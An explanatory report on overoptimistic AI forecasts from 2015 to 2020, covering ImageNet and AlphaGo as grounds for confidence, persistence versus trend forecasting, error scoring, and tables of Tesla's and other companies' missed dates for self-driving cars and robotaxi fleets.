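# Overoptimistic AI Predictions of 2015 to 2020: Self-Driving Cars, Radiology and IBM Watson

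## What was predicted, and what counts as a continuity forecast

Between 2015 and 2020, company executives and leading researchers made confident public predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) would soon do. Three became famous. Elon Musk of Tesla and the heads of several other companies said that cars would drive themselves by about 2020. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, in five years or perhaps ten, as quoted by the podcast Data Skeptic. IBM raised the prospect that Watson, its question-answering computer, would transform cancer care.

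People now cite these predictions mostly as examples of overoptimism. But in 2021, forecasters who predicted the test scores of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, guessed too low. Given errors in both directions, whether people who expected steady AI progress were right on average depends a good deal on what "steady" and "on average" mean.

### Why confidence was high

People following AI in 2016 had good reasons to expect a lot from it, and the best came from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. Starting in 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions for scoring AI systems. A program could make five guesses per image, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong.

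The winner in 2010 got 28.2% of the images wrong, and the winner in 2011 got 25.8% wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network, a program with 60 million adjustable numbers that learns from labelled examples, and cut the error to 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) calls 2012 a turning point, and by 2013 the vast majority of entrants had switched to the same kind of network. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 6.7% for 2014 and 3.57% for 2015.

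In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by a Microsoft team (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), reported an image-classification error of 4.94%, against 5.1% for a human annotator who had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 test images. Human errors came largely from fine distinctions (the set includes 120 kinds of dog) and from not knowing that a category existed. The network still failed on pictures that most people find easy, and it missed 38% of the spotlights. The paper's title includes the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", but on about the ninth page He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

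This reasoning extended easily to medicine. Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's remark in person, recalls finding the argument compelling at the time because success with images had set off the AI boom and radiologists work with images.

Watson had supplied an earlier reason for confidence. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two best-known champions of the US quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with $77,147 against their $24,000 and $21,600. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the machine took about three seconds to run hundreds of algorithms on each clue at once, score the possible answers against the evidence it found, and press the buzzer if its confidence was high enough. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reported two things that make the win somewhat less impressive. When its confidence was high, Watson could press the buzzer in as little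 as 10 milliseconds, which is very hard for a person to beat, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. It also answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. IBM nevertheless turned to medicine straight away, with plans for a physician's assistant that might be ready in as little as 18 months.

Google DeepMind built a program, AlphaGo, to play Go, a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that people had thought the first of these feats was at least a decade away. In a post after the second match, Google admitted that the result had surprised its own team and argued that it boded well for other problems,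 but said human-like general intelligence was still "a long way" off. The most visible forecasting error of early 2016 was therefore too much caution, and anyone who learned from it would have moved their predicted dates earlier.

### Persistence and trend

A continuity forecast is a forecast that AI will continue to develop much as it has recently, with no sudden break. It comes in two forms, which people often confuse.

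The term "persistence forecast" comes from meteorology. The Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry defines it as a forecast that current conditions will continue, and adds that meteorologists often use it to measure the skill of other methods. Someone who thinks "AI can't do this, and I see no reason for that to change" is making a persistence forecast.

Trend extrapolation is a forecast that the recent rate of change will continue. In its simplest version, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds the average past change once for every step ahead:

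$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T + h \cdot \frac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$$

Here $y_1$ is the first observation, $y_T$ the latest, and $h$ the number of steps into the future. The forecast extends a straight line drawn from the first observation to the latest.

Suppose the best score on some benchmark has been rising 10 points a year and now stands at 60 out of 100. For three years from now, the persistence forecast is 60 and the trend forecast, which is what "steady progress" means in ordinary speech, is 90. Neither forecaster expects a surprise, but if the score turns out to be 80, the first has underestimated AI by 20 points and the second has overestimated it by 10.

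Extending the trend has its own problem, because the result depends on the scale. In five years the same line reaches 110 out of 100, so at some point the forecaster must bend it or measure something else. On ImageNet, the winning error fell from 11.7% to 6.7% between 2013 and 2014. A forecaster who treats that as a fall of 5 points predicts 1.7% for 2015, while one who treats it as a fall of 43% predicts 3.8%. The outcome was 3.57%, closer to the second forecast, but a forecaster could not have known from the 2013 and 2014 figures alone to prefer it.

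A person can extrapolate a trend without a benchmark. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine learning researchers stated how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. A researcher who answers "ten years" and "20%" implies another 40 years at the same pace. The economist Robin Hanson devised this approach and found that it gave much later dates than direct forecasts did.

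Continuity forecasts are hard to beat. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' political predictions, and according to Collins's summary in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, simple rules that carry the recent past forward did better than the experts. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* also allows that a method of this kind is sometimes the best one available. It is less clear whether this holds for AI, where a field can halve its error rate in a year or two, while in politics the most likely outcome is often that little changes.

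### Forecasts, promises and remarks on a stage

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen. A promise commits the speaker to making it happen, and a company can make one in good faith while privately thinking it will probably fail. A sales target need not be a forecast either, since managers may deliberately set it high to push staff or attract customers. A remark on stage is often a real forecast, but the speaker has only a few seconds in front of a live audience and no time to state conditions.

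How much we can learn from a failed prediction depends partly on who made it. Musk and IBM were talking about products their own companies meant to sell, while Hinton was a scientist talking about someone else's profession. A company that misses its own date may have misjudged the technology, or it may have known the date was optimistic. Gans also distinguishes Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depends on many things outside Hinton's field.

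Anyone can score a prediction if it has an event, a date and a probability. The event must be described clearly enough that people who disagreed beforehand will agree afterwards on whether it happened. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives an example from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Entrants had to give the probability that a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

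By contrast, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote in *Automated Vehicles for Safety* that fully autonomous cars and trucks "will become a reality". It gave no date, so nobody can ever show the prediction to be wrong. IBM did give a date for its physician's assistant, but the words "possibly" and "as little as" left room for it to arrive much later.

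The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his predictions more carefully. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of them, most marked either "no earlier than" or "by" a certain year, and he has graded them every January since without changing their wording. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also describes a grade he had to add later, "hemming and hawing", for outcomes he had not foreseen. It mostly covers events that seem to have happened well before he said they would, but in which people the company does not mention are still helping the machine.

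Brooks gave no probabilities. Researchers in the 2016 survey did, but their answers varied with the form of the question. One group estimated how long it would take for AI to have a given chance of being able to do a truck driver's job, and their median answer for a 90% chance was 20 years. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen within 20 years, and their median answer was 75%. There is no good way to decide which of these is the field's forecast, so anyone who scores the survey has to pick one or score both.

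### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a system can do in a test or demonstration, and deployment is its use at scale in ordinary work or life. AI Impacts asked only about capability. Its instructions to researchers included "Think feasibility, not adoption", and it counted an individual task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. By that definition, a task can be feasible for decades without anyone using a machine for it.

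Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one. The successes of 2011 to 2016 were all successes of capability. Capability is enough in Go, because winning the game is the whole task. Watson's quiz victory also showed capability, but a physician's assistant is something that doctors have to buy, trust and fit into their day. A trend line through quiz scores or image errors can't predict when they will do that.

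Cars need a finer scale. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" first meant a family car that could go anywhere its owner asked without a driver, either on board or remote, and that people now use the phrase for taxi services. To avoid this confusion, engineers use six levels of driving automation, which the standards body SAE defines in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table lists SAE's name for each level, a plainer description from NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, and examples from an SAE chart (2021).

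| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
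| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, under some conditions | Takes over when the car asks | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives alone within set limits | Rides | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives alone on all roads, in all conditions | Rides | As level 4, but everywhere |

A level describes the feature in use and the role that its designers gave the human. A person who stops watching the road while using a level 1 feature is negligent but is still the driver. A product's name does not determine its level either. Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars* pointed out that Tesla itself classed its "Full Self Driving" feature as level 2. NHTSA avoids the term "self-driving" partly because people often misapply it to cars that they must still supervise.

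The gap between levels 4 and 5 may matter most to a forecaster. The prediction "Cars will drive themselves by 2020" comes true at level 4 if a few driverless taxis operate in one sunny suburb, but level 5 requires a car that can handle every road in the country, including in snow.

### Measuring a miss

Signed error is how far a forecast missed, with a plus or minus for the direction. For dates, it is the year the event happened minus the forecast year. If an event happened in 2024, a forecast of 2020 has a signed error of +4 years, an overestimate of AI, and a forecast of 2030 has a signed error of −6 years, an underestimate. If the event has not happened yet, the forecast is unresolved and its error has only a lower bound. For example, if an event forecast for 2020 had still not happened by the end of 2026, the error is at least +6 years.

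The same idea works for scores, with a plus sign when the forecaster expected more progress than occurred. The table below applies it to the ImageNet contest. The persistence forecast is the previous year's winning error, and the trend forecast is that error minus the number of points it fell the year before.

| Year | Winning error | Persistence forecast | Signed error (points) | Trend forecast | Signed error (points) |
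|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4% | 25.8% | −9.4 | 23.4% | −7.0 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 16.4% | −4.7 | 7.0% | +4.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 11.7% | −5.0 | 7.0% | −0.3 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 6.7% | −3.1 | 1.7% | +1.9 |

The persistence forecast underestimated progress in all four contests, by 5.6 points on average. The trend forecast's average signed error was only −0.2 points because its misses in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. It missed the 2012 jump by almost as much as persistence did, then extrapolated from that jump and overshot in 2013. Its typical miss, ignoring the signs, was 3.5 points. Four contests prove little, but they do show that a method can have an average error near zero and still be wrong by a wide margin in most years.

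For forecasts that come as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take a forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that did not. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is 0.065. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (The tournament of 2011 to 2015 used Brier's original formula, which also adds the squared gap for the event not happening and so doubles these numbers.)

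A Brier score squares each error, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and removes the sign. A forecaster who gives 90% to a breakthrough that never comes scores 0.81 on that question, as does one who gives 10% to a breakthrough that does come. Opposite errors can therefore cancel in an average of signed errors but never in a Brier score, so a forecaster can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

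## Tesla's dates for a car that drives itself

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has put dates on self-driving cars almost every year since 2013, so his predictions are unusually easy to check. In September 2013, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he said that cars should be able to drive themselves for 90% of all miles within three years. He allowed more time for full autonomy, saying in October 2014 that he expected that by 2023 an owner would be able to get into the car, fall asleep and wake up at the destination.

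In December 2015, Elon Musk told Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, that he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", on any road and in any conditions. He thought regulators would need about another year to approve it, or five or more in some places, and said the car would have to be less likely to crash than a human driver. Only 15 months earlier, Korosec noted, Musk had estimated that the technology would take five or six years.

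In between, Tesla had released Autopilot, which steered and changed lanes on highways while the driver watched the road. Musk now thought Tesla had all the pieces and only needed to refine them and make them work in more environments. He cited no measure of progress from which he could have extrapolated.

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had "full self-driving hardware" (reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, 2016). The hardware consisted of eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer. The software to use it would not arrive until 2017 (Burgess, *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware*, 2016). Musk told reporters that the hardware was capable of level 5, according to The Drive. He also set a goal that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New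 York without anyone touching it, even to charge it. In February 2018, after that date had passed, he told investors that the trip would probably happen in three months, or six "at the outside" (CleanTechnica, *Honest Thinking*).

The most ambitious forecast came in 2019. In February Musk said he was certain that Tesla would have the technology for a fully self-driving car by the end of the year, though regulators might delay the rollout (Newcomb, 2019, *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up*). At an investor day in April he predicted that Tesla would have robotaxis, cars for hire with no human driver, in 2020, and that there would be over a million of them within "maybe a year and three months". The forecast depended on the software, because customers already owned hundreds of thousands of cars with the hardware, and Musk expected them to rent these out once the software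 was good enough.

The table below lists the main predictions. "At least" marks an unresolved forecast.

| Said | Event | Promised for | Outcome by early December 2026 | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | Owner can sleep until the car arrives | 2023 | Not yet | At least +3 |
| June 2015 | Full self-driving | 2018 | Not yet in customers' cars | At least +8 |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy on any road | 2017 | Not yet | At least +9 |
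| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York untouched, charging included | 2017 | Still impossible in mid-2025 | At least +8 |
| Feb 2019 | Car fetches its owner and drives door to door with no intervention | 2019 | Owners must still supervise | At least +7 |
| Apr 2019 | Tesla robotaxis in some places | 2020 | First rides without a monitor in January 2026 | +6 |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 | At least +6 |
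| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for level 5 | 2020 | Works on most roads, supervised | Too vague to score |
| Jan 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a human | 2021 | Customers' cars still need a human | At least +5 |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | Level 4 taxis from January 2026, customers' cars at level 2 | +3 for taxis |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Taxis in Texas from January 2026, none in California | At least +1 |
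| Jan 2025 | Paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Monitors in all the cars until January 2026 | +1 (seven months) |
| July 2025 | Taxi service for about half the US population | 2025 | Eight metropolitan areas | At least +1 |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in two states | Due this month |
| Oct 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due | – |

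The last date came from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. For the coast-to-coast drive, the lower bound rests on a remark by Fortune (2025) that Teslas could not recharge themselves, which rules out the trip as Musk had described it. Musk has met some dates that were only weeks or months away. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself from the factory to a buyer's home, about 15 miles, on the schedule he had given earlier that month, and Cybercab production began in April 2026 as planned, though slowly. (The Cybercab is a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals.)

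### A wait that hardly shrinks

Musk's date for a car that drives itself kept moving back. In December 2015 he said it was about two years away. In May 2017, when asked when a driver could sleep at the wheel, he again said about two years. In April 2019 his estimate was between one year and 15 months. From 2020 to 2023 he mostly said "this year", and in October 2024 he said "next year".

Between December 2015 and October 2026, a span of ten years and ten months, the promised date slipped by nine years and five months, from about December 2017 to Elluswamy's date of about May 2027. That is an average of more than ten months for every year that passed. The real slippage may be larger, because only the first promise covered any road and any weather.

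Tesla planned to let owners start adding their own cars to its taxi fleet in 2020. In July 2025 Musk said that this would happen "confidently next year", and in October 2026 Tesla again said next year.

The oldest of the early forecasts was the most accurate. In 2014, Musk gave a date of 2023, which is so far three years off, while the date he gave 14 months later is so far nine years off. Autopilot's arrival was real progress, but it seems to have made his forecasts worse.

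Someone who predicted every January from 2016 on that owners would not be able to sleep in their moving Teslas that year would have been right ten times in a row, and is almost certain to be right about 2026. But this kind of persistence forecast, which assumes that nothing will change, will be wrong in the year it finally happens and can't help identify that year in advance. The ten missed dates are also not ten separate tests of AI forecasting, because they mostly concern one event and each new date repeated the same underlying misjudgment.

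### How Tesla's method works

Tesla's cars have cameras that film the road. A neural network uses the video to locate lanes, vehicles and people, estimate how the vehicles and people are likely to move, and choose the steering and speed. Tesla collects recordings from customers' cars, trains a new version of the network on them and sends it to the cars over the internet. Korosec described the fleet as a network in which all the cars learn what one car learns.

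In the same interview Musk described a "shadow mode", in which the software computes what it would do while a person drives. Tesla can then compare the software's choices with the driver's and estimate how often the software would have crashed. Musk thought regulators would approve self-driving once such data showed statistically that the car was safer than a human driver.

Tesla's 2016 cars had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but its taxis now rely on eight cameras. Competitors such as Waymo, Google's sister company, add lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and prepare detailed maps of each area they serve. Tesla's approach is cheaper per car and in principle isn't limited to mapped areas. If the software is good enough for every road, Tesla can switch on self-driving in millions of cars at once. This is the serious argument behind the forecast of a million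 robotaxis, and in 2025 Fortune still wrote that Tesla could grow faster than Waymo for much the same reason.

A car that drives itself on every road is much harder to build than a taxi that drives itself in one city. A taxi operator can choose a city with wide streets and little snow, learn its odd junctions, stop service in a storm, keep staff nearby for cars that get stuck, and add a second city when the first one works. A car that Tesla sells to the public has to cope wherever the buyer takes it. Musk understood this in 2015. He told Korosec, while dismissing a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage, that a demonstration is easy and that the hard part is software for millions of roads in winter, rain and dust. He spoke of "8 billion corner cases", meaning rare situations.

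A car must be even more reliable if no one is supervising it. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a month will have to step in about once a year and will probably think the car drives very well. But US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. If every mistake led to a crash when nobody was watching, the car would crash about 50 times as often as a human driver. Musk made a similar point in 2017, when he said that a car that crashes one time in a thousand isn't safe enough to fall asleep in.

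Suppose also that each year's version halves the mistakes. A 50-fold improvement takes between five and six halvings, so this car would need more than five years to reach the human level. Each version would be clearly better than the last, and for most of that time an owner would hardly notice how far the car still was from the human level.

### What a Tesla can do in late 2026

Owners can buy "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which Tesla markets in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". It steers, changes lanes, navigates and parks on nearly all roads, but the driver has to supervise it throughout, which makes it level 2. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes a debate in June over whether the system is "effectively" level 4. SAE's levels depend on the human's intended role, so driving well doesn't qualify a system for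 a higher level. According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), 1.7 million people pay for the system, and its latest version, V15, began to reach North American cars on 21 November.

Many owners will never get more than supervised driving in the cars they have. HW3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, is in about 4 million cars, according to 金融界's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders that a fault makes HW3 move data in and out of memory at about an eighth of its successor's speed, instead of the intended third. Schock's *Tesla HW3* (2026) reports that HW3 will therefore not support unsupervised driving, and that Tesla plans to offer owners a discount or let them transfer the package to a new car. The cars of October 2016 had an even older computer, so Tesla's claim that they already had the hardware for full self-driving was wrong.

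On a call with investors in October, Elluswamy said he expected unsupervised driving in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. A few private buyers may get it sooner in the Cybercab. Tesla has promised to deliver the first Cybercabs by the end of 2026 to customers who will more or less be beta testers, Hogan reported in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. The car has no steering wheel, so its owner cannot take over. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do this is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

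The taxi service has come much further. It opened in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and invited riders. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat with an emergency stop button, so the cars were not yet strictly robotaxis. In January 2026 Tesla began to run some of them without a monitor. By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reported that dozens of Cybercabs joined the fleet on 3 September.

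Tesla now carries passengers without a human monitor in the car in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its cars around San Francisco still have safety drivers. The cars without monitors are level 4, since they drive themselves within set areas. Tesla was able to remove the monitors by accepting limits on where the cars can drive, which its original plan was meant to avoid.

Courts and regulators have judged Tesla's claims differently. Investors sued in 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about the timing of self-driving cars. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case and accepted Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "puffery", vague corporate optimism that the law does not treat as a factual claim. The investors were free to try again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was stricter about the product names. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's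 decision that Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance was deceptive, and gave the company time to change the marketing or face a one-month suspension of its right to sell cars in the state. Tesla no longer offers Autopilot. NHTSA is checking Tesla's certification of the Cybercab and looking into allegations that Tesla's taxis ignore speed limits near schools.

### Late but coming

Tesla argues that self-driving is late but on its way, and that its cars have become much better with each version. Musk has admitted to being "a little optimistic" about time. The cars have improved since 2015, when Autopilot handled highways. A test version for city streets reached a small group of owners in October 2020 and every North American buyer of the package in November 2022. A little over three years later, Tesla was carrying passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car. In May 2026 NHTSA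 said that recent Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new benchmark for driver assistance. Tesla says that V15 handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version.

Tesla also cites crash figures showing that cars using its supervised system have one ninth as many major accidents as the US average, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Those cars had attentive drivers, and the US average includes many older cars with fewer safety features, so the comparison is weak evidence of how safely the car would drive alone.

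The figures for taxis are more relevant. In July 2026 Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, wrote. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record of that length can prove. If crashes happen at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is

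$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-rn}$$

Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without such a crash. A fleet that crashed four times as often would still have about a 5% chance. The July record was encouraging, but too short to show that the taxis were as safe as human drivers.

The record has since improved. By October the taxis had covered about 3.3 million unsupervised miles, and Tesla reported, according to 财闻, that they caused no injuries and hit no pedestrians or cyclists from 22 January to 18 October. In January 2026, crash reports to NHTSA and Tesla's stated mileage had implied about one crash per 55,000 miles, while most of the cars still had monitors. Human drivers have about one per 200,000 miles, counting minor, unreported crashes.

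"Late but coming" fairly describes the taxis, which arrived six years after the date Musk gave in 2019. Nobody can test the same claim about customers' own cars without a date, and Tesla has missed every date it has given for them except the latest, which is still in the future.

Regulators can't account for much of the delay. Musk often named them as the main uncertainty, calling their approval "the big unknown" in April 2020. Texas has fewer restrictions on driverless cars than most states, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, yet Tesla kept monitors in its cars there until 2026. Waymo had driven over 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, so permission was available to a company whose cars were ready.

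The million robotaxis promised for 2020 are now one of the targets in Musk's pay package. Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars, about 0.13% of that number. When it will reach a million depends almost entirely on how one extends the trend. It will take over a thousand years if Tesla keeps adding cars at its average monthly rate since June 2025, but about two years if the fleet keeps multiplying as fast as it has over that period. Growth from a dozen cars is a poor guide to growth from a thousand, so the two-year estimate is probably far too optimistic, but the thousand-year estimate already looks too pessimistic because Tesla now builds its taxis on a production line.

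## Robotaxi fleets promised for 2018 to 2021

Most of Tesla's competitors chose the easier problem, a level 4 taxi service in part of a city. Between 2013 and 2018, these companies announced launch dates, usually between 2018 and 2021. Almost all of the companies missed them, and several have since given up building self-driving cars.

### What the companies promised

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a level 4 car in commercial operation in 2021, for ride-hailing or ride-sharing. It planned to build the car in high volumes, without a steering wheel or pedals. Its test fleet was then growing to about 30 cars. According to Emerj's *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, Ford skipped level 3 because its engineers had dozed off while testing cars that might need them to take over.

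John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further the following month. He predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. As part of his evidence, he cited a fall in the share of Americans aged 20 to 24 with a driving licence, from 92% in 1983 to 77% in 2014. Extending that fall, about half a percentage point a year, to 2025 would still leave 72% with a licence. Zimmer was counting on a sharp break from the trend once robotaxi rides became cheaper than owning a car.

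In November 2017, General Motors (GM) told investors that it would launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 (The Star, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*, 2017). GM's president, Dan Ammann, said the technology would be ready in 2019 for large-scale use in the most complex environments "if we continue on our current rate of change" (Edelstein, *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*, 2017). Ammann was extrapolating, but he did not name a measured quantity to extrapolate from or the level it had to reach for the technology to be ready.

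GM had a strong commercial motive. Ammann told the same investors that one self-driving car could bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary car. That estimate has proved more accurate than the promised launch date. At the end of 2025, according to Brooks, Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year from perhaps two or three thousand cars. That is over $100,000 per car per year, before expenses.

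Nissan (2013) promised several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" by 2020. In support, its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, cited his earlier promise of a mass-market electric car by 2010, which he had kept. He later gave 2020 as the date for autonomous cars in cities and "probably 2025" for driverless ones. By 2020, Nissan had sold cars with driver assistance but no autonomous ones.

The Chinese search company Baidu gave several dates for its driverless cars. *Baidu Again Promises Its Driverless Cars Are Coming Soon* (Cendrowski, 2016) reported a goal of a driverless car by 2018 and mass production by 2020, but it also quoted Baidu's finance chief as saying three years and five years, or 2019 and 2021. A year later, Baidu and the carmaker BAIC agreed to aim for mass production of level 4 cars by 2021 (Yicai Global, *Baidu, BAIC Team Up to Mass Produce Level 4 Autonomous Cars*).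 In November 2018, Baidu announced plans to produce a level 4 car in volume with another carmaker, and its chief executive declared that the era of autonomous passenger vehicles had arrived (Baidu, 2018).

*Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (Waymo, 2018), published in March 2018, announced plans to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to Waymo's fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020, with up to 20,000 to follow in the first two years of production, which suggests a date of about 2022. Route Fifty (2018) took the target to be a million trips a day in 2020. In May, FCA US (2018), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, announced that Waymo, which had received 600 minivans so far, would take up to 62,000 more. Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo gave no timing for the full order. Both carmakers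 also said that Waymo would open a self-driving service to the public before the end of 2018.

| Said | Company | Event | Promised for | Outcome by early December 2026 | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2013 | Nissan | Several "Autonomous Drive" models | 2020 | Driver assistance | Too vague to score |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | High-volume level 4 car without steering wheel | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least +5 |
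| Sept 2016 | Lyft | Most rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not yet | At least +5 |
| Sept 2016 | Lyft | Private car ownership nearly over in big US cities | 2025 | Not yet | At least +1 |
| Sept 2016 | Baidu | Commercial driverless cars | 2019 | Driverless taxis from 2022 | +3 |
| Nov 2017 | GM | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides from 2022, closed 2024 | +3 |
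| Mar 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 3,800 cars and 90,000 trips a day | At least +4 |
| May 2018 | Waymo | Self-driving service for the public | 2018 | With safety drivers in 2018, without them in 2020 | +2 |

The three forecasts that came true late were all about starting a service. The forecasts about volume (a mass-produced car, most of Lyft's rides, a million trips a day) are all unresolved. The companies expected the capability a few years too early, and their forecasts of deployment have so far been off by much more.

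Other carmakers made smaller promises. Honda, Toyota and Hyundai aimed for cars that could drive themselves on highways in 2020, and Hyundai's target for city driving was 2030. In 2016 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody was close to level 5, but that several companies would very likely have level 4 cars in specific areas within a decade. He was right about both. The market research firm IHS expected only several thousand autonomous vehicles on the road by around 2020, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). Even this was too early for the US, where Waymo and Tesla together have about 5,000 robotaxis today. IHS had just raised its forecasts substantially, partly because carmakers were investing more, so its estimates partly reflected the companies' own optimism.

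### Ten million cars and twenty executives

Business Insider made a widely repeated forecast that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. According to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*, Business Insider's analysts counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction", which covered features that Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti already sold. The analysts expected the first fully autonomous cars in 2019, but thought these would still need a person behind the wheel for legal reasons. They expected large numbers of truly driverless cars well after 2020. Futurism also noted that the forecast covered only cars with a human operator.

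The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the forecast of 10 million cars without the analysts' definition, just after describing Tesla's planned drive from Los Angeles to New York. Under that definition, the forecast may well have come true, since lane centring and adaptive cruise control had become common by 2020. As a forecast of driverless cars, it was more than a thousand times too high.

Politicians also adopted the industry's dates. In November 2017 Philip Hammond, then Britain's finance minister, said that fully driverless cars would be on British roads by 2021. Parliament took until 2024 to pass the law that allows them.

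Brooks keeps a slide of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, 18 of them had come due, and by his count none of those had come true, either on time or later. He chose the predictions to show how strong the hype had been, so they are not a fair sample of what informed people expected. Including Pratt's forecast, for example, would have improved the score.

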